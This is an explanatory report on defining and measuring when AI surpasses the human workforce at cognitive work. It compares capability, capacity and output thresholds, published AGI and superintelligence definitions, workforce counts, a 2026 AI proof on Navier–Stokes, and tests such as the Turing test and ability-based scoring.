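# Defining and measuring the point at which AI outperforms the human workforce at cognitive work

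## The question and the terms it needs

Several heads of AI companies predict that artificial intelligence will soon surpass the whole of humanity at mental work. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said AI might be smarter than any single human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest, and "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by about 2030 or 2031. In a later post, covered in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*, he wrote of AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence.

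The change of wording matters because a sum needs a unit, and Musk didn't name one. In the Davos conversation, he did offer a formula for the economic output of robots, which is the number of robots times their average productivity. Intelligence has no agreed equivalent, so anyone who wants to check the prediction has to decide what would count as it coming true. There are at least three possible definitions.

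The *capability threshold* is the point at which AI does each task in a stated set at least as well as the comparison group, the humans it is compared with. That group may be a median adult, an expert, an organised team, or everyone. Most talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, concerns this threshold, including the claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was also describing this threshold when he forecast in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, a prediction quoted in Lockwood's collection of such forecasts. AI could pass only this threshold if it matched office staff at every task but the world had only enough chips to run a few million copies of it.

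*Compute as People*, by Casey Milkweed, gives rough figures for that example. On software tasks that models could already do, about half an hour on an H100, then a standard data-centre chip, replaced an hour of expert labour. The world had some 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do 8 million hours of labour every hour, compared with roughly a billion knowledge workers. A chip can run for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so those chips could do the work of some 34 million full-time workers, still only about 3% of the human total. The figures are out of date, since chips have multiplied and running costs have fallen, but they show that models can be capable of a task while the available chips supply only a small fraction of the labour that humans do.

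The *capacity threshold* is the point at which the amount of AI labour that existing hardware can supply equals the total amount of human labour, measured in hours or an adjusted unit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar prediction when he said that by the end of 2028, data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. AI would pass only this threshold if data centres could run enough copies to match every hour that people spend on mental work, but the copies still failed at long projects and many went unused because there were too few customers.

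The *output threshold* is the point at which AI accounts for more of what cognitive work produces than humans do. Altman described something close to this in September 2025, when he imagined AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy (Fortune, 2025). However, he was counting tasks, which may differ greatly in value, and his figure was below half. AI would pass only the output threshold if it wrote most of the world's software and handled most customer enquiries, and this output was worth more than what humans still produced through cognitive work, but it ran for fewer hours than people work and whole professions remained beyond its ability.

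This report uses these three names to group definitions that others have published under other labels. The names are not established terminology, and some published claims fall partly into two of the categories.

All three thresholds concern *cognitive tasks*, meaning work whose result can be delivered as information without physical action by the worker, such as writing a contract but not laying a pipe. The restriction follows a gradual change in how researchers talk about AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The definitions then covered only cognitive work, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

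### Models, agents and copies

A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which the program makes predictions about huge quantities of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and continues it one *token* at a time. A token is a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. AI companies meter and charge by the token, so token counts are one input to estimates of how much work AI does.

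An *agent* is a model that takes many steps towards a goal in a session, using tools. To fix a software bug, for example, an agent can read the code, change it, run the tests, look at what failed and try again. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The same model can perform quite differently in different harnesses.

Researchers compare systems with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score of 70% means little without a *human baseline*, the measured score of people who took the same test under stated conditions. Even a good baseline doesn't show whether a system has abilities that the test left out. When a law graduate passes the bar exam, employers infer many abilities that the exam did not test, because in humans those abilities tend to accompany the tested ones. Mitchell warned in Scientific American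 that this inference may fail for a machine with the same score.

Comparing AI with all of humanity makes sense only because developers can copy a model. A company pays for training once and can then load the file of finished weights onto as many machines as it can buy or rent, each serving many sessions at once. A hospital that needs another radiologist has to find someone with many years of education, whereas another copy of a model needs only hardware and power. Musk told the World Economic Forum audience that electricity was already the limiting factor. Copying increases the amount of work a model can do much more than it improves the model's ability. All the copies have the same gaps, so if a model cannot read a certain kind of diagram, a million copies will mostly fail on it too. Making many attempts does help when someone can easily check the answers and keep the good one.

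### How many people do cognitive work

The human side of the comparison starts with the number of people in work, which official statistics give fairly well. UN News (2026) reported a projection by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, that 4.9% of the world's labour force, or 186 million people, would be unemployed in 2026. Dividing 186 million by 4.9% gives a labour force of 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion have work. Figures for informal work give a similar total. Around 2.1 billion people work informally, and the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* puts the informal share of employment at 57.7%, which also implies about 3.6 billion people in work. Because both estimates draw on much the same national surveys, their agreement supports the arithmetic more than the underlying count.

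The size of the human workforce is a headcount. According to Our World in Data's *Work and Employment*, a person counts as employed after a single hour of work for pay or profit in the survey week, so someone who cleans windscreens for coins counts the same as a full-time engineer. Students, retired people and unpaid carers fall outside the labour force, although they think as much as anyone. The human workforce is therefore smaller than "all human minds", which number more than eight billion, and a prediction about one does not carry over to the other.

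The number of people who do mainly cognitive work is much less certain. They are popularly called "knowledge workers", a term usually defined as people whose main capital is knowledge and expertise, such as physicians, architects, engineers, lawyers and academics. The definition stresses non-routine problem-solving, but labour statistics sort people by occupation and have no such category. The nearest official group consists of managers, professionals and technicians, which the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) classes together as high-skill. This group is a poor match because it includes nurses and surgeons, whose work is largely physical, and excludes clerks, whose duties in the official description that the WHO reproduces are to "record, organise, store, compute and retrieve information".

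Another approach is to count the jobs people could do entirely from home, on the theory that such jobs mostly produce information. VoxEU's *Working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimated the number by combining a survey of labour-market experts around the world with each country's mix of occupations. At the World Bank, Garrote Sanchez, Gomez Parra and colleagues based their estimate on the tasks each job involves and also accounted for whether workers had internet access. The consultancy Forrester used a looser definition in *The Global Information Worker Population Swells To 1.25 Billion In 2018*, counting anyone who used a phone, computer or tablet for work for at least an hour on a typical day.

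| Who counts | Source | Share of world employment | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals and technicians | ILO | 20.1% (2023) | about 720 million |
| Jobs people could do from home, by expert survey | VoxEU | 18% | about 650 million |
| Jobs people could do from home, allowing for internet access | Garrote Sanchez and colleagues | about 20% | about 720 million |
| "Knowledge workers", with no definition | Casey Milkweed | not given | about 1 billion |
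| Daily users of a device for work | Forrester | not given | 1.25 billion (2018) |

Where a row gives a share, the headcount is that share of 3.6 billion workers. The first three rows are close partly by luck. The two home-working studies nearly agree on the share for the world but differ widely on low-income countries, where one puts it at 13% and the other at about 4%. Internet access probably explains much of that difference, but lacking it is a poor reason to exclude anyone here, since a bookkeeper without a connection still does cognitive work. Forrester's definition would include even a courier who follows a map on a phone. Its count more than doubled in six years, from 478 million in 2012, and the amount of cognitive work in the world seems unlikely to have grown that much.

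A reasonable working figure for the number of cognitive workers is 700 million to 1 billion. Adding clerks to the ILO's high-skill group raises the figure, and removing hands-on professionals lowers it. Nobody has counted the hours of cognitive work inside other jobs, such as a farmer's planning or a builder's estimates. These statistics therefore cannot support a claim that AI has overtaken the human total by a factor of less than two.

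The workers are also spread very unevenly across countries. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, found that office and knowledge work, including clerical work, makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. They lacked sufficiently detailed data for China, which leaves a serious gap in any world total. Pay differs too, with white-collar workers earning an average of $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India, after adjustment for local prices. Comparing capacity in hours treats those two workers as equal, while comparing output in money gives the American more than four times the weight.

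### What AI could do and what employers use it for

Economists use *exposure* to mean the working time that current AI could save in a task or an occupation. It measures feasibility. Researchers at the ILO built one widely used index from a Polish catalogue of 29,753 job tasks. They asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to extend the judgements to the rest. In May 2025 the ILO reported that, on this index, 7.5% of the world's workers are in highly exposed occupations and 16.3% in moderately exposed ones. Even among managers, professionals and technicians, the two groups together make up only 35.3%. The judgements date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what AI can now do.

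Adoption is separate from both exposure and job loss. The ILO cautions that high exposure does not mean a job will disappear, and an employer can use AI heavily and still keep all its staff. Murugan and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts where people use AI by comparing their national exposure estimates with usage data from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that it does. The estimates ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and a rise of 0.10 was associated with a twelvefold rise in use of Claude per person. But a country's income and its share of white-collar jobs predicted usage just as well without the exposure measure. None of these data measure how much work the AI did.

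AI may be able to do a job long before employers use it for that job, so the capability threshold could come years before the output threshold. According to Lockwood, Amodei expected in 2026 that AI would be able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years, and he allowed another one to five years for it to spread into white-collar roles. The output threshold could also come first, because employers can give AI a great deal of work before it can do everything.

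They can do so because of *jagged capability*, a profile in which a system is far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. The image comes from the "jagged technological frontier" that the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described in a field experiment on knowledge workers. Human abilities are uneven too, but people know fairly well which human skills go together, and they misjudge machines when they expect the same pattern. Jaggedness matters most for the capability threshold. If the stated set has a thousand tasks and AI surpasses people on 990 of them, its average may look superhuman even though it has not met the threshold.

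The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Working as agents, they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI has since moved on to research-level mathematics problems.

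## Choosing the humans to compare with

A claim that AI outperforms humans means little unless it is clear which humans are being compared. An AI that drafts better contracts than the median adult may still draft worse ones than a junior lawyer, who in turn would do worse than a large firm with a month to work on the contract. Published definitions of AGI and of *superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI far above human level across virtually all domains, use comparison groups that range from one ordinary person to eight billion people working together.

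### Comparisons with one person

The lowest standard in common use is the typical person. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as composing a symphony or developing a new scientific theory. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his predicted date is that much later if AI is compared with exceptional people rather than typical ones.

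*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues expressly reject comparison with "a superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people know and can do, so an AGI in this sense needn't have the specialist knowledge of a tax lawyer or a chemist. They accordingly call their subject human-level AI, as opposed to economy-level AI, and they don't offer their score as a predictor of automation. However, a full score on their tests, which are adapted from the batteries psychologists use on people, represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not an average graduate. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for AI that could take over the economy because it does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply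 than people.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes "levels of AGI" based on percentiles instead of a single threshold. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms every human, and if it does so across a wide range of non-physical tasks, Morris and colleagues call it ASI. They would compare an AI's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Limiting the comparison to skilled adults matters because most adults cannot read an X-ray at all, so an AI could beat 99% of the population at it and still be worse than every radiologist.

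Even the top level of this scale compares the AI with people one at a time. An AI that outperforms each of a hundred engineers may not outperform them as a team. The scale is also incomplete, because Morris and colleagues declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass at a given level. They expected the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people don't perform consistently at everything either.

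OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It didn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or money. Morris and colleagues thought the definition fitted their "Exceptional" level best, but objected that some activities that take intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no well-defined price. They also objected that a system may be capable of valuable work that it never does for legal or social reasons, which is the difference between the capability threshold and the output threshold. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft have reportedly also defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which involves no comparison with humans. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. heise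 online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes how OpenAI has more recently given AGI less weight in its statement of principles.

Many people use a phrase like "anything a human can do", which sets a higher standard than it seems to. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a July 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI meeting this standard would have to match both Einstein and a champion programmer. It would need the abilities of a genius in every field, which no person has. The post criticizes commentators who present this standard as human level and then call AGI distant because current models don't meet it, when almost no human does either. One commenter replied that the high standard is more useful because most people can't do the interesting things that humanity does. That reply is stronger when the comparison is with the workforce, because employers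 pay actuaries and chip designers for skills that the median adult lacks. An AI that knew only as much about chip design as the median adult would be no use to them.

*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from the essay series Keep the Future Human, explicitly adopts the high standard by defining "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Only a large group of such experts would together have that range. The essay reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise.

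### Comparisons with groups

Amodei's best-known definition combines the ability of each copy of a model with the number of copies. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his description of "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Such a model can do anything a remote worker can do through a computer, and it carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

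He then asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses who take ten cognitive actions for every one that a human takes. In an hour they would do as much work as 500 million people, which is fewer than the 700 million to 1 billion who do mainly cognitive work. Amodei's country would pass the capacity threshold only if we count the nights and weekends its copies can work, which raises the figure to 2.1 billion. But each of its inhabitants would be far more capable than the typical worker.

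In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) defines a *t-AGI* as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task. A 1-second AGI recognises objects in pictures and answers trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI beats experts at exam papers and at most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as giving a legal opinion. A 1-month AGI also beats them at what they could do in a month, such as founding a startup or writing an operating system. At one year, the tasks include practically everything, because people can almost always break longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts.

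Ngo applied the time limit only to the humans. He set aside how much computing power the AI gets because he expected that an AI able to do a task could nearly always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power. He insisted on experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks, so a comparison with "most humans" would not mean much in coding or chess.

Ngo also defined a *(t,n)-AGI*, which beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Even a (t,1)-AGI is a higher bar than a t-AGI, because it has to beat every person rather than most experts. A commenter pointed out that eight billion people cannot practically collaborate on anything for a year. The comparison makes sense only if the organisers may leave most of them idle and use the subset that works best.

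A system's *t* is hard to determine when its abilities vary widely across tasks. Completing day-long software tasks does not make an agent a 1-day AGI, because the definition concerns most cognitive tasks. One reader asked how to classify a system that is at the 1-second level on some tasks and the 1-day level on others. Another suggested using the time at which the system reaches expert level on most tasks, and noted that the answer then depends on what counts as a cognitive task.

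In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the most detailed bar for outperforming a group of people. They use AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. At a minimum, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 200,000 person-years, about the effort of an entire research field or a large corporation. A system that only matched experts in every field would fall between their AGI and their ASI, though they accept that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything.

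| Source | Term | Humans compared with | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, in The Decoder | Minimal AGI | A typical person | What most people typically do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI | One well-educated adult | Ten areas of cognitive ability |
| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks |
| Morris and colleagues | ASI | Every individual | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
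| OpenAI | AGI | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work |
| Keep the Future Human | Full AGI | Top experts in each field | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | A Nobel Prize winner, times millions of copies | Most relevant fields |
| Ngo | (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI | Any group drawn from everyone, for a year | Cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, for ten years | Virtually all tasks |

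### What the humans know when they start

In the discussion under Ngo's post, Steven Byrnes raised the main objection to t-AGI, that a "1-second task" may take an expert decades of preparation. The physicist Edward Witten could instantly answer many questions in string theory from intuitions built up over his career, and no AI of 2023 could match his answers. Byrnes suggested specifying that the human starts out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet.

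Byrnes gave another example from his own experience. He had once helped with the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had developed a set of concepts specific to that device. If someone proposed a weaker laser, he could list the consequences at once, even if the question had never come up before. For Byrnes, the ability that mattered was building those concepts, which made the quick answer possible.

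Ngo answered that his framework covers this, because the time limit includes time spent learning. If the task is a month of original research on a lidar, an AI must be a 1-month AGI to beat humans at it. If the task is to answer the questions that one expert has been studying, the examiner has chosen questions that suit the expert, and GPT-4 could probably answer some questions about lidar in general that the expert couldn't. To avoid this cherry-picking, Byrnes proposed that Witten pose a question that no AI has any prospect of answering and then answer it himself. Ngo replied that an AI could equally pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes considered the one-second limit cheating, since the AI would fail Witten's question however long it ran. Ngo considered the limit essential, because he compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a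 bounded time.

They also disagreed about whether a task's length determines how hard it is. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing new research on lidar may both take a person a month. Byrnes expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought large language models would never manage the research without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise guess. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 count against the strongest form of Byrnes's doubt, though they come from a field where a program can check every step.

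Byrnes's first point still applies to a comparison with the workforce, despite Ngo's reply. Employers hire people who have already spent years learning, which is longer than Ngo's longest time limit. Another commenter noted that becoming a surgeon, or learning higher mathematics from scratch, takes more than a year. An AI might match people in every existing profession and still be unable to learn a new one for which no training data exist, in which case people would keep a role as new kinds of work arose. Anyone who states a value of *t* should therefore also state what the experts already know at the start of that time.

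### Three meanings of "collective"

Musk's phrase "smarter than all of humanity collectively" could refer to the best person for each task, to people working as a coordinated group, or to everyone's total output. To distinguish these formally, let *s(i,k)* be the score of person *i* on task *k*, and *A(k)* the AI's score on the same task.

The **pool** consists of the best person for each task, with no teamwork:

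P(k) = the highest s(i,k) among all people i

The AI matches the pool if A(k) ≥ P(k) for every task in the stated set. *Keep the Future Human* uses roughly this standard for full AGI.

The **team** is the best group that someone could assemble for the task. Write *S(g,k)* for the score of a group *g* whose members work together for a stated time with stated tools:

G(k) = the highest S(g,k) among all groups g of up to n people

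A group may have a single member, so G(k) is never lower than P(k) when the time and tools are the same. Genewein and colleagues similarly define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size.

The **sum** adds up what people actually produce. If person *i* completes *q(i,k)* units of task *k* in a year, and each unit has value *v(k)*, the human total is

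H = the sum of v(k) × q(i,k) over all people i and all tasks k

The AI passes the sum if its total, computed with the same values, exceeds H. When the values are in money, this is the output threshold. Matching the pool or the team would instead be a capability threshold with a very demanding comparison group.

Suppose three specialists take three tests. The first scores (90, 40, 40), the second (40, 90, 40) and the third (40, 40, 90), while an AI scores 80 on each test. Every specialist averages about 57, so the AI beats each of them on average. But if we take the best specialist's score on each test, the pool scores (90, 90, 90), and the AI loses to it on all three. A newspaper could truthfully report that the AI had outperformed every specialist in the study, yet an employer with access to all three would get better results from a specialist than from the AI on every task, leaving cost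 aside.

The percentile method gives different results for the same scores depending on who counts as skilled. On each test, the AI beats two of the three people. If all three count as skilled, it passes the 50th percentile and qualifies as "Competent". If only the person who scored 90 on that test counts as skilled, the comparison group is that one person, and the AI scored lower.

Suppose the tests were combined into one project whose quality is that of its weakest part. Each specialist working alone would score 40, and the AI would score 80. The specialists working as a team would score 90 if they lost nothing in dividing up the work and passing it on. If misunderstandings and delays lowered the team's score by more than 10 points, the AI would do better than the team, even though at least one specialist is better than the AI at each part. Real projects always have some such losses, so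 results from separate tests can understate how well an AI would do against a team.

The sum gives a different result again, because developers can add copies of the AI. If each specialist spends an hour on his or her own subject, the three produce 270 points of work. Three copies of the AI produce 240 and four produce 320, so the fourth copy takes the AI past the human total without making it better at anything. This assumes that four answers worth 80 points can replace three worth 90. That may be nearly true for routine customer enquiries, but a patient who needs a diagnosis worth 90 can't use two worth 80 instead.

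### Which tools the humans may use

People with better tools can do more, so a bar defined by human performance rises as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could in principle reach ASI level on any task by first building an ASI and having it do the work. If that counted as human performance, no AI could ever surpass it. They therefore give their experts only the technology, textbooks and other cultural products of 2010. They judge that the group could not build an ASI and still solve the task within the ten years.

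A fixed date lets people compare AI systems from different years against the same standard. But nobody can run the test, because experts cannot forget what they have learned since 2010 and no one will assign 20,000 of them to one problem for a decade. A judge therefore has to estimate how such a group would have done.

The 2010 group is also the wrong comparison for some purposes. An employer deciding in 2026 whether to replace staff with AI has staff who already use AI. Similarly, Morris and colleagues would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the realistic alternative. They left open whether human baselines in general should include such tools, and thought the answer might depend on the task.

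Altman has gone furthest in the other direction, comparing AI with people who can use AI themselves. In remarks quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*, he suggested defining superintelligence as a system that would do a better job as US president, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory than any person could, "even with the assistance of AI". Suppose people with the tools of 2010 score 70 on a task, an AI alone scores 80 and people working with that AI score 85. The AI has surpassed humans if the comparison is with people using 2010 tools, but not by Altman's standard.

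Genewein and colleagues considered a related definition, which they call *human obsolescence*. A system would count as ASI if it performed virtually identically alone and together with a large group of people. Writing A+H for the AI and the people working together, the condition is

S(A+H, k) ≈ A(k) for virtually all tasks k

The AI in the last example fails this bar because people add five points. Genewein and colleagues think the bar is higher than their main one, potentially much higher, since people might still add something long after AI had surpassed any group working without it.

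Even in chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, programs surpassed the best human years before they made human help worthless. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for some time afterwards a person working with several programs could beat a program playing alone. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person usually contributed little chess judgement and mostly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed. Then the programs became so strong that this no longer helped. Later, strong programs with quite different approaches made choosing between them worthwhile again, but by then another program was making the choice.

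Genewein and colleagues set the obsolescence test aside because it "invites a common oversight". Even if people could add nothing to a powerful ASI's cognitive work, someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. If the test's condition were met, readers might overlook this and conclude that people no longer had any part to play. One practical advantage of the test over the 2010 standard is that researchers can run it on existing systems, by giving the same tasks to an AI alone and to the AI with a group of people.

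### The Navier–Stokes proof as a test case

In September 2026 an AI system solved a problem that no human mathematician had solved in the roughly 90 years it had been open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A second AI model translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

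The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year. That is an upper limit for the group, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem along the way, but it excludes other groups that tried different versions of the question. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. This fits Ngo's expectation that an AI able to do a task at all would need only a tiny share of the world's computing power.

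The AI beat the pool on this one task, because no person had a proof. It is harder to say whether it beat the team, because no one had ever put thousands of coordinated mathematicians on the problem, and 440 working years is a small fraction of the 200,000 person-years in the comparison that Genewein and colleagues propose. People were also getting close. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the line of attack that the AI-assisted teams relied on, and had already constructed solutions that reach unlimited speed under a force that is not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining hurdle was to make the force smooth. A large human group building on the same published work might have cleared it. The credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and several AI models, and he appeared to suggest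 that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from that work. OpenAI denies having seen it.

Solving one problem, however famous, gives only one value of *k*, and a test of "virtually all tasks" needs a result for nearly every task. Morris and colleagues classed AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow even though they credited it with outperforming the world's top scientists at that task. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is far more general than AlphaFold, but the proof is evidence only about mathematics.

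It is also evidence from a favourable case. OpenAI started its agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. When they unexpectedly solved a related question about fluids without friction, the company judged Navier–Stokes the most promising and moved agents there from the other Millennium problems. A success chosen in this way shows what the system could do at its best, but is much weaker evidence of how it would do on a problem picked at random. Mathematics also suits large groups of agents because a computer can check a finished proof and thousands of failed attempts do no harm, whereas failed attempts could harm a company that let 10,000 agents test pricing strategies on its customers.

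People also helped the AI. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions of the question to separate groups of agents. Partway through, they used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this guidance. To apply the obsolescence test, OpenAI would have to run the same agents again without that help and see whether they still reached a proof.

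## Testing general cognitive ability

Researchers have proposed tests of general ability, as opposed to skill at a single task, since 1950. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen, from conversation with a hidden judge to video games and scientific discovery, and notes that none is generally accepted. The tests also differ in which humans they use as the standard, and several have no measured human baseline.

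### The Turing test and the Legg–Hutter measure

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is which. He expected that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. If interrogators pick the machine as the human half the time, they cannot tell the two apart.

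Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games of this kind for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with students and paid online participants as both the interrogators and the hidden humans. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular sort of person, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. They took the same model for the human 36% of the time when it had only minimal instructions, and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

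The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both sets of instructions, so the difference came from how it presented itself. A system far better than people at mathematics would have to hide this to win. The 2025 result therefore has little bearing on whether AI can do cognitive work.

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the opposite approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence without reference to humans. They imagine an agent acting in an *environment*, which is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a market. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

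Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π,μ) over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(π,μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. If that program has 10 bits, the environment gets a weight of about one thousandth, and if it has 20 bits, about one millionth.

Nobody can compute this sum. To be sure of K(μ), one would have to show that no shorter program simulates the environment. Some shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Researchers have built practical approximations, such as a test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that generates its environments automatically. Even a perfect approximation would be a poor way to compare AI with the workforce, because simulating an accountancy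 firm takes a far longer program than simulating noughts and crosses, so the firm would get almost no weight in the sum.

### Scores based on human psychology

For more than a century, psychologists have given many different tests to the same people and worked out which scores tend to rise and fall together. This work led to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing, and divides these into narrow ones, such as linking two unrelated pieces of information. Almost all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

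Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult. They took ten components from the theory's broad abilities and weighted them equally, at 10% each, to reward breadth.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6% | 10% |
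| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and making images | 0% | 4% |
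| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total is the sum of the ten scores, each of which is itself a sum. General knowledge, for instance, has five areas worth 2% each, with questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. To test memory storage, an examiner might tell the system a story and ask about it after a delay, or correct the system once and check whether it follows the correction in later conversations.

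Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but don't provide a fixed set of questions. Anyone can do the assessment by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two examiners could reach different totals. The standard of a well-educated adult is also based on a judgement about what such a person can do. No sample of adults has taken the whole battery, so nobody knows how many would score 100%.

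The 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. A model with full marks on the other seven abilities and GPT-5's scores on these three would total 77%. Extrapolating from the rise from 27% to 57% to predict when AI will reach 100% would therefore be a mistake unless these three abilities also improve. In August 2026 the project's website showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so this framework has no official score for any current leading model.

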